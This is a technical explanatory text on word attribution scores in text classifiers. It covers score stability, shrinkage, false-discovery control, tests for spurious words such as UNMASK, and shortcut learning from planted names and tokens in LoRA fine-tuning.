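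High overlap does not show that a method's scores reflect what the classifier learned. The same study compared each trained classifier with a copy whose classification layers had been replaced with random ones. The overlap fell to 29% for SHAP but stayed at 69% for the gradient norm, so much of the gradient norm's stability has little to do with what those layers learned. The same caution applies to *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022), which found that its own attribution method, ALTI, gave more consistent scores than gradient methods across ten BERT models with different pretraining seeds. Developers can also train for stability. The method in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) raised the overlap of attention-based scores from 33–44% to 41–56%.

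Scoring whole sentences instead of tokens does not consistently make the results more stable. In *More Than Words*, Zafar and colleagues compared two BERT classifiers trained on IMDB from different starting weights. The top 25% of sentences were identical for 53% of the reviews, while the top 25% of tokens were never identical. However, a review has far fewer sentences than tokens, so an exact match is much easier for sentences. On Wikipedia articles, tokens were more stable than sentences for all four encoders. SHAP's token scores also varied between runs on an unchanged model, so part of the disagreement between the two classifiers was estimator error, which could be measured by scoring each model twice.

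All these studies compare scores within single texts. A global score should be more stable, because some of the differences between models vary from text to text and cancel in the average. But averaging over more texts cannot remove a consistent difference, such as the one between the models in which "Tuesday" scored 0.62 and −0.02.

### Shrinking the scores of rare words

A minimum number of occurrences keeps the rarest words from topping a ranking by chance, but it treats a word just above the limit like one with thousands of occurrences. Shrinkage instead pulls every score towards zero, and pulls uncertain scores further. It starts from a prior, an assumption about how widely the true scores of words vary. If the prior has a mean of zero,

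shrunk score = mean × prior variance / (prior variance + squared standard error)

With a prior standard deviation of 0.2, the score of "Tuesday" becomes 0.30 × 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0144), or about 0.22. The table adds two other invented words whose scores also have a standard deviation of 0.60:

| Word | Occurrences | Mean | Standard error | Shrunk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gondola | 3 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
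| Tuesday | 25 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| also | 400 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

Shrinkage reverses the ranking. "Gondola" loses three quarters of its score, and "also" loses almost nothing.

The analyst can estimate the prior variance by subtracting the words' average squared standard error from the variance of all their means. For a word with only three occurrences, a standard deviation pooled over many words is safer than one calculated from three scores. The main risk is that a bell-shaped prior shrinks the few large scores too much, because most words have almost no influence while a few have a great deal. If "gondola" really adds 0.80, its shrunk score of 0.20 would hide a serious fault. The analyst should therefore also list the original means and look for more texts that contain the rare words with the largest means.

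### False alarms in a long list

Testing many words also produces false positives. If an analyst tests 20,000 words at the 5% level and none of them has any influence, about 1,000 will still appear significant. The average influence of "Tuesday" is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.012. About 250 of the 20,000 words would be at least that far from zero by chance.

The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A word's average influence would then have to be 4.7 standard errors from zero, and the test would miss many real effects. False-discovery control is usually more suitable because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported words. The standard version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. For a limit of 10%, it finds the last position k at which the p-value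 is no more than 0.10 × k / 20,000, and reports the first k words. "Tuesday" would be on the list only if about 2,500 words had p-values of 0.012 or less.

Testing fewer words makes it easier to find the ones that matter. The analyst can leave out rare words, such as those that occur in fewer than ten texts, as long as they set this limit before looking at the scores. It also helps to test whether a score exceeds a minimum size, such as 0.1, instead of zero, because in a large enough dataset even "the" will have an average that differs significantly from zero, though it may be only 0.01. Words chosen for their high scores will usually score lower on new texts, so it is best to choose them using one half of the texts and estimate their influence on the other half.

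Retraining is a poor way to test a whole vocabulary. With only five models, a word's average influence would have to be nearly 40 standard errors from zero to stay significant after a Bonferroni correction. It makes more sense to search for influential words with one model and many texts, and then retrain to check a short list.

These tests work for signed means but not for mean absolute values, because estimator error pushes those above zero even for a word with no influence. Morzywołek and colleagues note that other tests of variable importance have a similar problem, because zero importance is the lowest possible value, and they use an approach that avoids it. For word scores, one solution is to score each occurrence twice, with independent random orders, and average the products of the two scores. If a word has no influence, the two errors are as likely to have opposite signs as the same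 sign, so the average product differs from zero only by chance.

### Testing kinds of word

Grouping the words also reduces the number of tests. Beyer and Frassinelli (2025), in *Linguistic Features in German BERT*, classified German newspaper articles into eight topics. They divided the articles into ten parts, or folds, and trained with each fold left out in turn, using five random initialisations each time, which gave 50 models. Any two training sets from different folds share eight ninths of their texts, so the design tests the effect of new starting weights better than the effect of new training data.

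One study computed KernelSHAP scores and kept the top 10% of tokens with positive scores in correctly classified texts. It then compared how common each kind of word was among these tokens with how common it was in all the articles on the same topic. The frequency in all the articles serves as a chance baseline. If 5% of the words in sports articles are names, about 5% of the top tokens should be names even if the scores are random. Names were significantly more common than this baseline in seven of the eight topics. Numbers were more common than the baseline in politics, foreign conflicts, economy and crime.

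Nouns would fill much of any list simply because they are common, and the baseline corrects for this. Estimator error matters less here than for single words, because random errors make the top tokens look more like the text as a whole and so tend to hide differences. However, eleven kinds of word and eight topics give 88 comparisons, and about four would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Chance could therefore explain a difference found in only one topic, but the result for names is too consistent for that.

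A baseline can also be too low. Beyer and Frassinelli counted 5,360 top tokens whose grammatical governor, such as the verb that a subject belongs to, was also a top token. They expected only 1,392 and concluded that the model gives extra importance to grammatically linked words. But their calculation assumes that top tokens are scattered at random over all the articles. The tokens come only from correctly classified texts and probably cluster in certain passages, where linked words are also close together. Comparing linked words with unlinked words at the same distance in the same text would be a fairer test.

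### Pooling over several datasets

An analyst may have scores for the same word from several datasets, such as reviews of films, books and restaurants. Combining all the occurrences into one average would let the largest dataset dominate and hide any differences between them. A random-effects mean assumes instead that the word has a somewhat different true score in each dataset, and estimates the average of these true scores. Each dataset gets the weight

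weight = 1 / (squared standard error + τ²)

where τ² is the variance of the true scores between datasets. If τ² is zero, precise datasets get much more weight than imprecise ones. If τ² is large, the weights are nearly equal, because even a very precise score describes only one dataset.

Suppose "Tuesday" scores 0.30, 0.02, −0.24, 0.27 and −0.10 in five datasets, each with a standard error of 0.12. The mean is 0.05. The variance of the five scores is 0.055. Subtracting the squared standard error, 0.014, leaves a between-dataset variance τ² of about 0.04, so τ is 0.20. The standard error of the pooled mean is 0.10. An analyst who assumed one true score for all five datasets would calculate a standard error of only 0.05 and be too confident that the word has almost no influence anywhere. In a sixth dataset, its score could easily be 0.3 or −0.2.

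A large τ² means that the word's influence depends on the source of the texts. If one classifier scored all five datasets, the variation must come from the texts, for example because the word appears in different phrases. If a separate classifier was trained on each dataset, the variation may also come from the training data, and a high score in only one dataset may be due to a peculiarity of that dataset. A word's influence can also vary for a good reason. "Quiet" is praise for a hotel room but a complaint about a loudspeaker, so its score should change. A small τ² doesn't prove that the word is relevant, since several datasets can share the same flaw, such as ratings written in the reviews.

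With five datasets, the estimate of τ² is very uncertain, so the separate scores should appear next to the pooled mean. For "Tuesday", they show that the average is small because positive and negative scores cancel, so the analyst should read the reviews behind the 0.30 and the −0.24.

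## Testing whether an influential word is irrelevant

Attribution scores cannot distinguish a spurious word like "Spielberg" from a relevant one like "enjoyable" if both have the same influence. The analyst needs other evidence, which can come from people's judgement, the labels in the training data, texts from another source, or edited copies of the texts.

### Asking people about each word

The simplest test is to ask people whether the word is relevant. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) had two annotators judge the words with the largest weights in simple word-count classifiers. The annotators marked a word as genuine if, all else being equal, they would expect it to be a determining factor in the label, and as spurious otherwise. They agreed on about 96% of the words, and most disagreements involved slang and abbreviations.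 They judged 90 of 264 words from film reviews and 119 of 219 words from e-book reviews to be spurious.

Annotators can largely agree and still be wrong. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, asked three crowd workers a similar question about each word and showed them sample sentences. The workers judged "recycled" irrelevant to the sentiment of film reviews, although it is usually a complaint about a film. They also judged "watering" irrelevant in restaurant reviews, where it probably comes from "mouth-watering".

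Asking annotators for one answer per word also ignores context. Wang and Culotta point out that "joke" is positive in a sentence about someone who tells funny jokes and negative in "This movie is a joke". Annotators should therefore see several sentences for each word. They should also have a written definition of the task, since they may otherwise disagree about cases such as written ratings.

To reduce the labelling work, Wang and Culotta trained a second classifier to recognise spurious words from 200 to 300 labelled examples. For each occurrence of a word, their method removes the word, keeps up to five words on either side, and finds the most similar passage elsewhere in the data. If the matched passages often have different labels, the word probably matters. For example, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" came from a positive sentence, and its closest match, "it's rare to see a movie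 that", came from a negative one. "Under the direction of Spielberg" matched "under the direction of Kevin", and both were positive.

The second classifier ranked a random spurious word above a random genuine one between 66 and 82% of the time, depending on the dataset, where guessing would give 50%. Many of its errors involved words with too few occurrences to find a good match. This is a drawback because many spurious words are rare names. The scores are accurate enough to decide which words a person should check first, but not accurate enough to replace that check.

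### Association with the label

Counting how often a word occurs with each label needs no annotators. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use the z-statistic

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

where n is the number of texts that contain the word, p̂ is the share of them that have a given label, and p₀ is the share one would expect if the word and the label were unrelated. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative texts, and a word occurs in 100 texts, of which 65 are positive. The standard error is √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05, so z = 0.15 / 0.05 = 3.

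Of the roughly 28,000 distinct words in SNLI, about 38 would reach a z-statistic of 3 by chance even if none were related to the label. Gardner and colleagues therefore applied a Bonferroni correction at the 1% level, which raises the threshold to about 5. To reach that threshold in the example, 75 of the 100 texts would have to be positive.

The z-statistic measures the strength of the evidence for an association, not the strength of the association itself. A word that occurs in 10,000 texts, 51.5% of them positive, also has a z of 3. The z-statistic avoids a problem with pointwise mutual information, an older measure that ranks words in a balanced dataset by p̂ alone and so puts words that occur only once at the top. In SNLI, the words with the strongest evidence included ordinary ones such as "for" and "to", which were associated with the neutral label, and "there" and "near", which were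 associated with pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first.

To check whether classifiers pick up these associations, Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a classifier trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-statistics to the 50 with the lowest. The classifier gave the label an average probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words with the highest z-statistics. For a classifier trained on RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference was only 2 points. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the classifier may treat the same words differently in a sentence. An average over 50 words also cannot show that the classifier relies on any particular one.

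Gardner and colleagues argue that in language understanding tasks, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. A competent reader does not judge a review by the word "amazing" alone, because the word can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence. If "amazing" mostly occurs in positive reviews, they argue, this reflects how people tend to use the word, and a classifier can exploit the pattern without understanding the review.

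They also show why such correlations are almost unavoidable in large datasets. Suppose "amazing" would be equally common under both labels, but the data collectors reject a fraction r of the negative texts that contain it. The share of texts with the word that are positive is then 1 / (2 − r). If r is 0.1, this share is 0.526, and z passes 5 once the word has occurred about 9,000 times. More data from the same source makes the correlation easier to detect but does not remove it.

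The claim makes sense for designing a test of language understanding, but it doesn't help debug a classifier, because it puts "amazing" and "Spielberg" in the same category. Gardner and colleagues themselves accept that the association of "amazing" with praise is useful to a developer who only wants accurate labels.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) makes this objection with the sentence "the pizza was amazing", assuming that both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Only the correlation with "pizza" is likely to fail on new data, because it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza but hard to imagine reviewers for whom "amazing" is a negative word. Changing "pizza" to "movie" also does not affect the sentiment, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it.

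Eisenstein also uses a toy grammar to show how rarely a dataset could meet Gardner and colleagues' standard. The verb phrase and the adjective would each carry no information about the label only if positive reviews contained phrases like "wasn't disappointing" as often as phrases like "was great", and negative reviews had the same balance. In such a dataset every z-statistic would be close to zero, yet removing "wasn't" would still reverse a review's meaning. A high z-statistic therefore does not show that a word is irrelevant, and the label can depend on a word whose z-statistic is low. Someone who knows the task has to decide which associations are suspicious.

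### Words that are necessary but not sufficient

Negation words are harder to classify as relevant or irrelevant than "pizza" or "amazing". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes a word's relation to a label with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that a text's true label would change if another suitable word replaced this one. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label would change that text's label to the one in question.

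A director's name has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency. "Not" has a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency. In one of their examples, the first sentence states that a differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and the second states that it "will not grow". The second sentence contradicts the first, but a reader couldn't tell without "not" or a word in its place. A good classifier therefore has to use the word. It goes wrong only if it predicts a contradiction whenever "not" appears, regardless of the rest of the text.

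A name such as "Spielberg" and a word such as "not" need different tests. To test "Spielberg", an analyst can substitute another name and check whether the prediction stays the same. Replacing "not" should change the prediction, so a change does not show that the classifier relies on the word too much. The analyst instead needs texts that contain "not" but have different labels. These texts necessarily differ in other words too, and those words may cause the classifier's errors.

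Joshi and colleagues tested MNLI-trained classifiers on sentence pairs with high word overlap in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. RoBERTa-large was right on 93.6% of the pairs from MNLI, but on only 56.2% of those from HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on word overlap. For BERT, the figures were 82.5% and 12.9%. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", so some of the errors probably come from unfamiliar grammar rather than word overlap.

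Both probabilities are averages over contexts, and even a film title can be relevant in some of them. "Titanic" is irrelevant to the label of most reviews that mention it, but it helps express the opinion in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". Measuring the probabilities properly takes a lot of human work, because people have to check the labels of the altered texts.

### Comparing datasets

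Another test assumes that words like "terrible" should matter in reviews of anything, while "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews. Wang and colleagues run one classifier on texts from two sources and score each word's importance in each source. They use attention weights as the scores, though integrated gradients worked about equally well. They subtract one score from the other and flag the words with the largest differences as possibly spurious.

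This also catches genuine words that belong to one subject, such as "delicious" in restaurant reviews. Wang and colleagues therefore add a step that replaces each suspect with synonyms and measures the change in accuracy. They assume that a classifier treats genuine words much like their synonyms, so a large change suggests a shortcut. For example, replacing "bread" with "loaf" in a complaint about a kitchen product changed the prediction from negative to positive. The table shows what share of the top 50 words the crowd workers judged spurious after each step:

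| Texts | Importance alone | After comparing datasets | After synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (films) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp (mostly restaurants) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Most of the improvement on the film and restaurant reviews came from the synonym swaps. The kitchen reviews were an easy case because most of the important words were already product or brand names such as "Cuisinart".

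Synonym swaps can also mislead. Wang and colleagues count a changed prediction after replacing "iPhone" with "iPod" as a sign of a shortcut, but these are different products, so the prediction could change for a legitimate reason. The test would also miss a shortcut in a classifier that treated every kitchen brand as a good sign, because replacing one brand with another would not change the prediction.

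The dataset comparison, like pooling word scores over datasets, misses any artefact that the datasets share. Ravuru and Srivastava note that shared artefacts are common when the same annotation procedure produced both datasets.

Wang and colleagues checked their method on biographies of surgeons and physicians, sampled so that gender helped to predict the occupation. Part of the correct answer was therefore known in advance. Six of the method's top ten words were gendered, such as "she" and "mrs.". On the product and film reviews, masking the confirmed shortcuts during training changed accuracy on reviews from other sources by between −0.2 and +1.4 points. Either these words had little effect on the other sources or the retrained classifiers learned new shortcuts.

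*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that needs neither labelled words nor a dataset from another domain. The test compares a suspect word's nearest neighbours, the words whose representations in the model are closest to its own, before and after fine-tuning. Chew, Lin and colleagues selected Amazon reviews so that every training review containing "movie" was negative. Before fine-tuning, the nearest neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music", and afterwards they included "disappointing" and "flawed".

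The spurious score is the average change in how positive these neighbours are. It was 67.4 percentage points for "movie" and 0.03 for "film", which had no planted association. The results are impressive, but the planted association was perfect, and the neighbours were scored by a classifier trained on unbiased data, which an analyst may not have. The score could also wrongly flag relevant words. "Delicious" might start close to words for food and move towards words of praise because the classifier has correctly learned that it is praise.

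### Proposing patterns and editing them out

A more direct test is to remove the suspicious word from real texts while keeping their meaning, and check whether the prediction changes. UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, automates this for single words and patterns of words. It does not start from attribution scores, but an analyst could replace its first step with a list of influential words.

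In that step, GPT-4o reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that recur but do not seem necessary for the task. It writes each pattern as a one-line program, such as one that checks whether the second sentence contains "never", "no", "not" or a similar word. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the programs for mistakes, and the software merges near-duplicates. For MNLI, this reduced 625 proposals to 172.

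UNMASK then searches for patterns associated with a label. It runs the programs on 70% of a sample of 5,000 texts and applies Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, with the false-discovery rate controlled at 5%. The odds ratio must be at least 1.5, and the association must recur in the other 30% of the texts. UNMASK keeps the ten patterns with the best combination of odds ratio, frequency and precision.

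UNMASK then runs a quick check of the classifier using only texts where the pattern points to the wrong label, such as negative reviews that mention "Spielberg". If the classifier misclassifies these reviews more often than others, the name may be causing the errors. But the reviews may differ in other ways, so UNMASK also edits the texts.

GPT-4o rewrites each text to remove the pattern while keeping the true label. The pattern's program checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without seeing the true label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. UNMASK confirms a pattern if the edits lower the probability of the associated label by more than 3 points on average and the change is significant at the 1% level. A full run on MNLI cost about $10 in model fees.

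On MNLI, this procedure confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same result for all three training seeds. The table gives some examples:

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in label's probability, BERT | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.5 | −15.0 points | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.3 | −11.1 points | Both |
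| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the first sentence, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.4 | −6.8 points | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.0 | −7.4 points | Neither |

The last row is only weak evidence that classifiers can ignore a pattern with a high odds ratio. Its average change of −7.4 points is larger than the change in the row above, which the test detected. With only 27 usable pairs for the last row, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of this size.

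The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is better supported. For the pattern in the fourth row, RoBERTa's predictions hardly changed across 78 pairs (p = 0.91). Each classifier is therefore worth checking directly, even when both were trained on the same data.

### What a meaning-preserving edit measures

An edited text usually differs from the original in several ways, so the measured change is roughly

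change = effect of the pattern + effect of other patterns removed with it + effect of the new wording + effect of any change in meaning

UNMASK normally removes all the verified patterns in a text at once. In one MNLI pair, the second sentence says that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". The edit changed this to say they "cannot" take that form because the style "is unknown", and removed "all" twice from the first sentence. This removed four patterns associated with contradiction. If each pattern had added 2 points to the probability of contradiction, the edit would lower it by 8, and UNMASK would record an 8-point drop for each pattern. Joint edits therefore overstate the effect of each pattern when the patterns favour the same label, and the effects partly cancel when the patterns favour different labels.

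On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled toxic or harmless, Ravuru and Srivastava also tried a stricter version of the test that removes one pattern and keeps the others. For BERT, joint edits confirmed all ten patterns, and single edits confirmed all except interjections (p = 0.068).

The same pagoda edit shows that new wording can also hide an effect. The program for negation detects "not" and "can't" but misses "cannot", so it counts the negation as removed. A classifier that treats "cannot" like "not" would hardly change its prediction, however much it relies on negation.

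Small changes in meaning can have the opposite effect. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label. Five of the six failures were among the 50 MNLI edits, a failure rate of 10%. In one, for example, "never" had become "rarely". If the true label changes in a tenth of the pairs and the classifier correctly lowers its probability by 60 points in those, the average falls by 6 points even if it uses no shortcut. The reviewer considered the five MNLI cases borderline, so the real error is probably smaller, but it could account for part of the effects of 7 or 8 points.

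In each of the sentiment datasets, SST-2 and IMDB, the filter found ten patterns, all of them lists of sentiment words such as "superb" and "excellent". Five patterns on SST-2 and eight on IMDB appeared in enough texts to test, and UNMASK confirmed none of them. The average changes were only 0.3 and 0.7 points. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because sentiment words express what the label measures. The results do not support their further claim that the models have learned to ignore these words. An edit that removes "superb" and keeps the review positive has to leave or add other praise, which the classifier can use instead. A meaning-preserving edit therefore cancels the legitimate part of a word's influence, so a word with a large Shapley value can still produce a null result. Removing one word from a long IMDB review also changes little anyway.

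The test can wrongly flag relevant words as irrelevant. On CivilComments, removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect of any pattern, lowering the probability of a toxic label by 67 percentage points. Insults are clearly relevant to toxicity. The edited comments may still have been hostile in politer language that the classifier failed to recognise. That would be a fault in the classifier, but the remedy would be to train it to recognise polite hostility, not to make it ignore insults.

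A control edit that rewords another part of the same text by about the same amount, leaving the pattern in place, would make these results easier to interpret. If it changes the prediction as much as the real edit does, the pattern is probably not the cause. Names allow a simpler test, because the analyst can replace "Spielberg" with another director's name and leave everything else alone. Trying several names is best, since any one of them may itself influence the prediction.

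### Repairing the classifier

Ravuru and Srivastava also use the confirmed patterns to repair the classifiers. The programs sort the training texts into groups by label and by whether a pattern is present. One repair method, deep feature reweighting, retrains only the classifier's final layer on an equal number of texts from each group, so that the pattern no longer predicts the label.

CivilComments is a good test because it has tags for eight identity groups, and classifiers often label harmless comments about such groups as toxic. The ten single words with the strongest association were all insults. UNMASK's patterns covered six of the eight groups without using the tags, missing only "male" and "female". For BERT, the repair raised worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the worst of the 16 combinations of identity and label) from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.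 An earlier repair that used hand-labelled groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1%.

This improvement does not prove that the patterns were irrelevant. Groups based on single words that had passed the same statistical filter raised worst-group accuracy to 68.2%, which was most of the gain. Even the unfiltered list of insults raised it to 64.8%, though results varied widely between seeds. The ranking also depends on the repair method. Product of experts uses a second model, which sees only the patterns, to reduce what the main model learns from them. With this method, UNMASK's patterns reached 66.0% and the insults 69.3%. With UNMASK's patterns, the classifier did better on harmless comments about every identity group and worse on toxic ones.

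For MNLI, a version of product of experts worked best. It raised accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0% for BERT and from 74.5% to 78.6% for RoBERTa. Deep feature reweighting of the final layer, the best method on CivilComments, lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by 3.4 points without making the model more robust. On IMDB, where UNMASK had confirmed no patterns, using unconfirmed patterns changed accuracy by only 0.2 points.

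### Patterns in reward-model data

Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing reward models, which score language models' answers during training. They ran only the proposal and filtering steps, so the results describe the data and not any reward model. In one part of the collection, answers of more than 300 words had an odds ratio of 6.4 for being rejected. In another part, answers that refused a request for personal information had an odds ratio of 161 for being preferred. In a third part, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the filter.

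Some of the patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava present as known biases of reward models are probably relevant. For example, refusing to give out personal information is often the right answer. The phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" is more suspicious. It had an odds ratio of 22.7 for being preferred in mathematics, although it has no bearing on whether an answer is correct. It may be typical of a language model that usually gets the answer right. A developer could test whether a reward model has learned to favour the phrase by adding it to incorrect answers and checking whether their scores rise.

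## Overfitting, shortcuts and how a classifier comes to rely on a word

Attribution methods explain a classifier's output without using the text's true label. If "Tuesday" has a score of +0.3, it raises the classifier's log-odds for the positive label by 0.3, whether the review is actually positive or negative. An overfitted word and a shortcut word can therefore have the same score, and the analyst needs labelled data to tell them apart. The two need different remedies, since more training data from the same source should weaken an overfitted word's influence but can leave a shortcut's influence as strong as before.

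### Three tests with labelled data

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, classify decision rules by the kinds of data on which they work. Applied to single words, the question is whether the word predicts the label in each kind of data:

| Kind of word | Example | Training data | New data, same source | Data from a new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
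| Overfitted | "Tuesday" | Yes | No | No |
| Shortcut | "Spielberg" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relevant | "excellent" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the middle row with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions instead of the shapes. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than chance when position no longer predicted the label. Both rules fit the training pictures, so the network could not have learned from them that shape was the intended rule. Similarly, if Spielberg's films get good reviews in the training data, nothing in the data shows that his name is a worse reason for a positive label than the word "excellent".

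An analyst can run the tests on the word scores themselves by reversing the sign of each score when the text's true label is negative, and then averaging. Suppose "Tuesday" always scores +0.3 and occurs in nine training reviews, eight of them positive. The average is 0.3 × 7/9, or about 0.23, so the word seems to help. If half of the new reviews that contain it are positive, the average across those reviews is zero, although the ordinary mean score is still +0.3.

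Chance patterns like this one are common. If 1,000 irrelevant words each occur in nine training reviews, and half of all reviews are positive, about 20 of the words will occur in at least eight positive reviews by chance. Checking whether a pattern has disappeared requires new reviews that contain the word. About 20 are usually enough to distinguish 80% positive from 50%, but distinguishing 60% from 50% takes about 200. A word can also be partly overfitted, for example if 90% of the training reviews that mention it are positive but only 60% of all reviews that mention it are.

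The result of the third test depends on which new source the analyst chooses. Like the dataset comparison of Wang and colleagues, the test misses artefacts that both sources share and can wrongly reject relevant words that are specific to one subject.

Another way to detect overfitting is to train new classifiers on fresh samples from the same source. "Tuesday" is as likely to lean negative as positive in the next sample, so its average score over several samples should approach zero, while a shortcut should keep its score. The samples should not overlap. Retraining on the same reviews with a new random seed shows how much scores vary between models, but every model is trained on the same nine reviews. Bootstrap samples have the same weakness because they redraw from those nine reviews. If a word keeps its score even though no sample links it to the label, the association may come from pretraining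 or from similar words.

### Actors' names in film reviews

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens tested how many examples it takes to create a shortcut. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews in which one actor's name went with positive labels and another's with negative labels. The names appeared in 72 of 24,862 training reviews, or 0.3% (the paper also gives 0.03%, which does not match its count).

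The researchers then inserted each name into test reviews with the opposite label. The "bad" actor lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%, and the "good" actor lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%. A single name thus changed about a third of the predictions. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the problem, because names that occur in 0.3% of the test reviews can change overall accuracy by at most 0.3 points. However, the classifier was not very accurate even without the inserted names, and a better one might have been less affected.

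The effect grew with the number of reviews that contained the names. It also depended on purity, the share of a name's reviews that have the expected label. At 80% purity, accuracy fell much less, by about 4 points according to the paper's text and nearly 10 according to its graph. Counting words in the training data would find the purest cases. On the z-statistic that Gardner and colleagues use, a word in 72 reviews that all have the same label scores 8.5, well above their threshold of about 5. At 80% purity, the word scores 5.1, barely above the threshold.

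Eshuijs and colleagues also found a few attention heads in GPT-2 that attend to names and shift the model towards a label before it has processed the whole review. The rest of the review can still change the prediction, but only if it outweighs this early shift.

They used these heads to build an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). The output of an attention head is a sum with one term per token, so it is possible to measure how far each term moves the model towards a label. In outline, the score of token j is

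HTAⱼ = Σ αⱼ × (oⱼ · d)

where the sum runs over the heads that affect the label, αⱼ is the head's attention weight on the token, oⱼ is the vector that the head computes from it, and d is the direction in which the logit of one label rises relative to the other. Unlike a raw attention weight, this score has a sign and refers to a particular label. It omits any influence that takes another route through the network, and, as with raw attention, part of a name's score may belong to earlier words.

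Switching off the heads that respond to the names reduced the loss of accuracy from 30 points to 6. This is stronger evidence than the scores alone because it shows that the heads cause most of the effect. A developer can also repair the classifier this way without retraining it, but should check accuracy on other reviews, since the same heads may help classify them.

### When one accidental token decides the label

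Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, studied tokens that could enter a dataset by accident, such as dates, country names and leftover HTML tags. They fine-tuned models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The addition to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, whose shared dimension is the rank. For a 768 by 768 matrix, a rank-1 addition has 1,536 adjustable numbers instead of 589,824.

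In the simplest experiment, every training text of one class contained a date at a random position, and no training text of the other class did. Sekhsaria and colleagues then put a date into all 25,000 test texts. The model assigned 98.7% of them to the first class when that class's training texts had contained the date, and 98.0% to the second class when the second's had.

The result is unsurprising, since the date alone was enough to classify every training text correctly. It doesn't show that LoRA caused the effect, because all the models used LoRA. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, had already found the same effect without LoRA. They put an unusual quotation mark before the second sentence in 10% of the MNLI pairs whose second sentence follows from the first. A DistilBERT classifier trained on these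 data predicted "follows" for every test pair with the mark, including those with other labels. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs was still 82%.

The rank of the LoRA addition had opposite effects depending on the amount of contamination. The next table shows how many points higher accuracy was on IMDB reviews with the inserted tokens than on the same reviews without them. In each case, half of the training reviews of one class contained the tokens:

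| Inserted tokens | Amount | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country names | One per review | 0.67 | 2.07 | 3.00 |
| HTML tags | One per review | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.84 |
| Dates | One per review | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.62 |
| Country names | 10% of review length | 8.25 | 4.40 | 3.92 |
| HTML tags | 10% of review length | 9.91 | 4.72 | 4.26 |
| Dates | 10% of review length | 11.54 | 4.58 | 3.95 |

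A higher rank increased the gap when there was one country name or tag per review, perhaps because the larger addition could learn a weak cue as well as the task. Single dates were an exception. With heavy contamination, a higher rank reduced the gap, which Sekhsaria and colleagues suggest is because a larger addition has room to learn the real task alongside the shortcut.

However, the gap is a poor measure of how much a model relies on the inserted tokens. The tokens always agreed with the true label, so they could only correct mistakes. A model with a higher rank may make fewer mistakes on clean reviews, which would leave fewer to correct and make the gap smaller even if the model relied on the tokens just as much. A better test would be to put the tokens into reviews with the opposite label, as in the experiment with the actors' names.

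Sekhsaria and colleagues conclude that larger models and longer training do not help. A model with 24 billion parameters still had a gap of 12.3 points after heavy contamination with dates. But longer training did help a smaller model, whose gap at rank 1 fell from 20.1 points after 500 steps to 5.3 after 30,000. The newer abstract of *LoRA Users Beware* emphasises that the LoRA set-ups that use the fewest resources are the most vulnerable to heavy contamination, and reports that no existing tool for checking or cleaning datasets removed the planted tokens.

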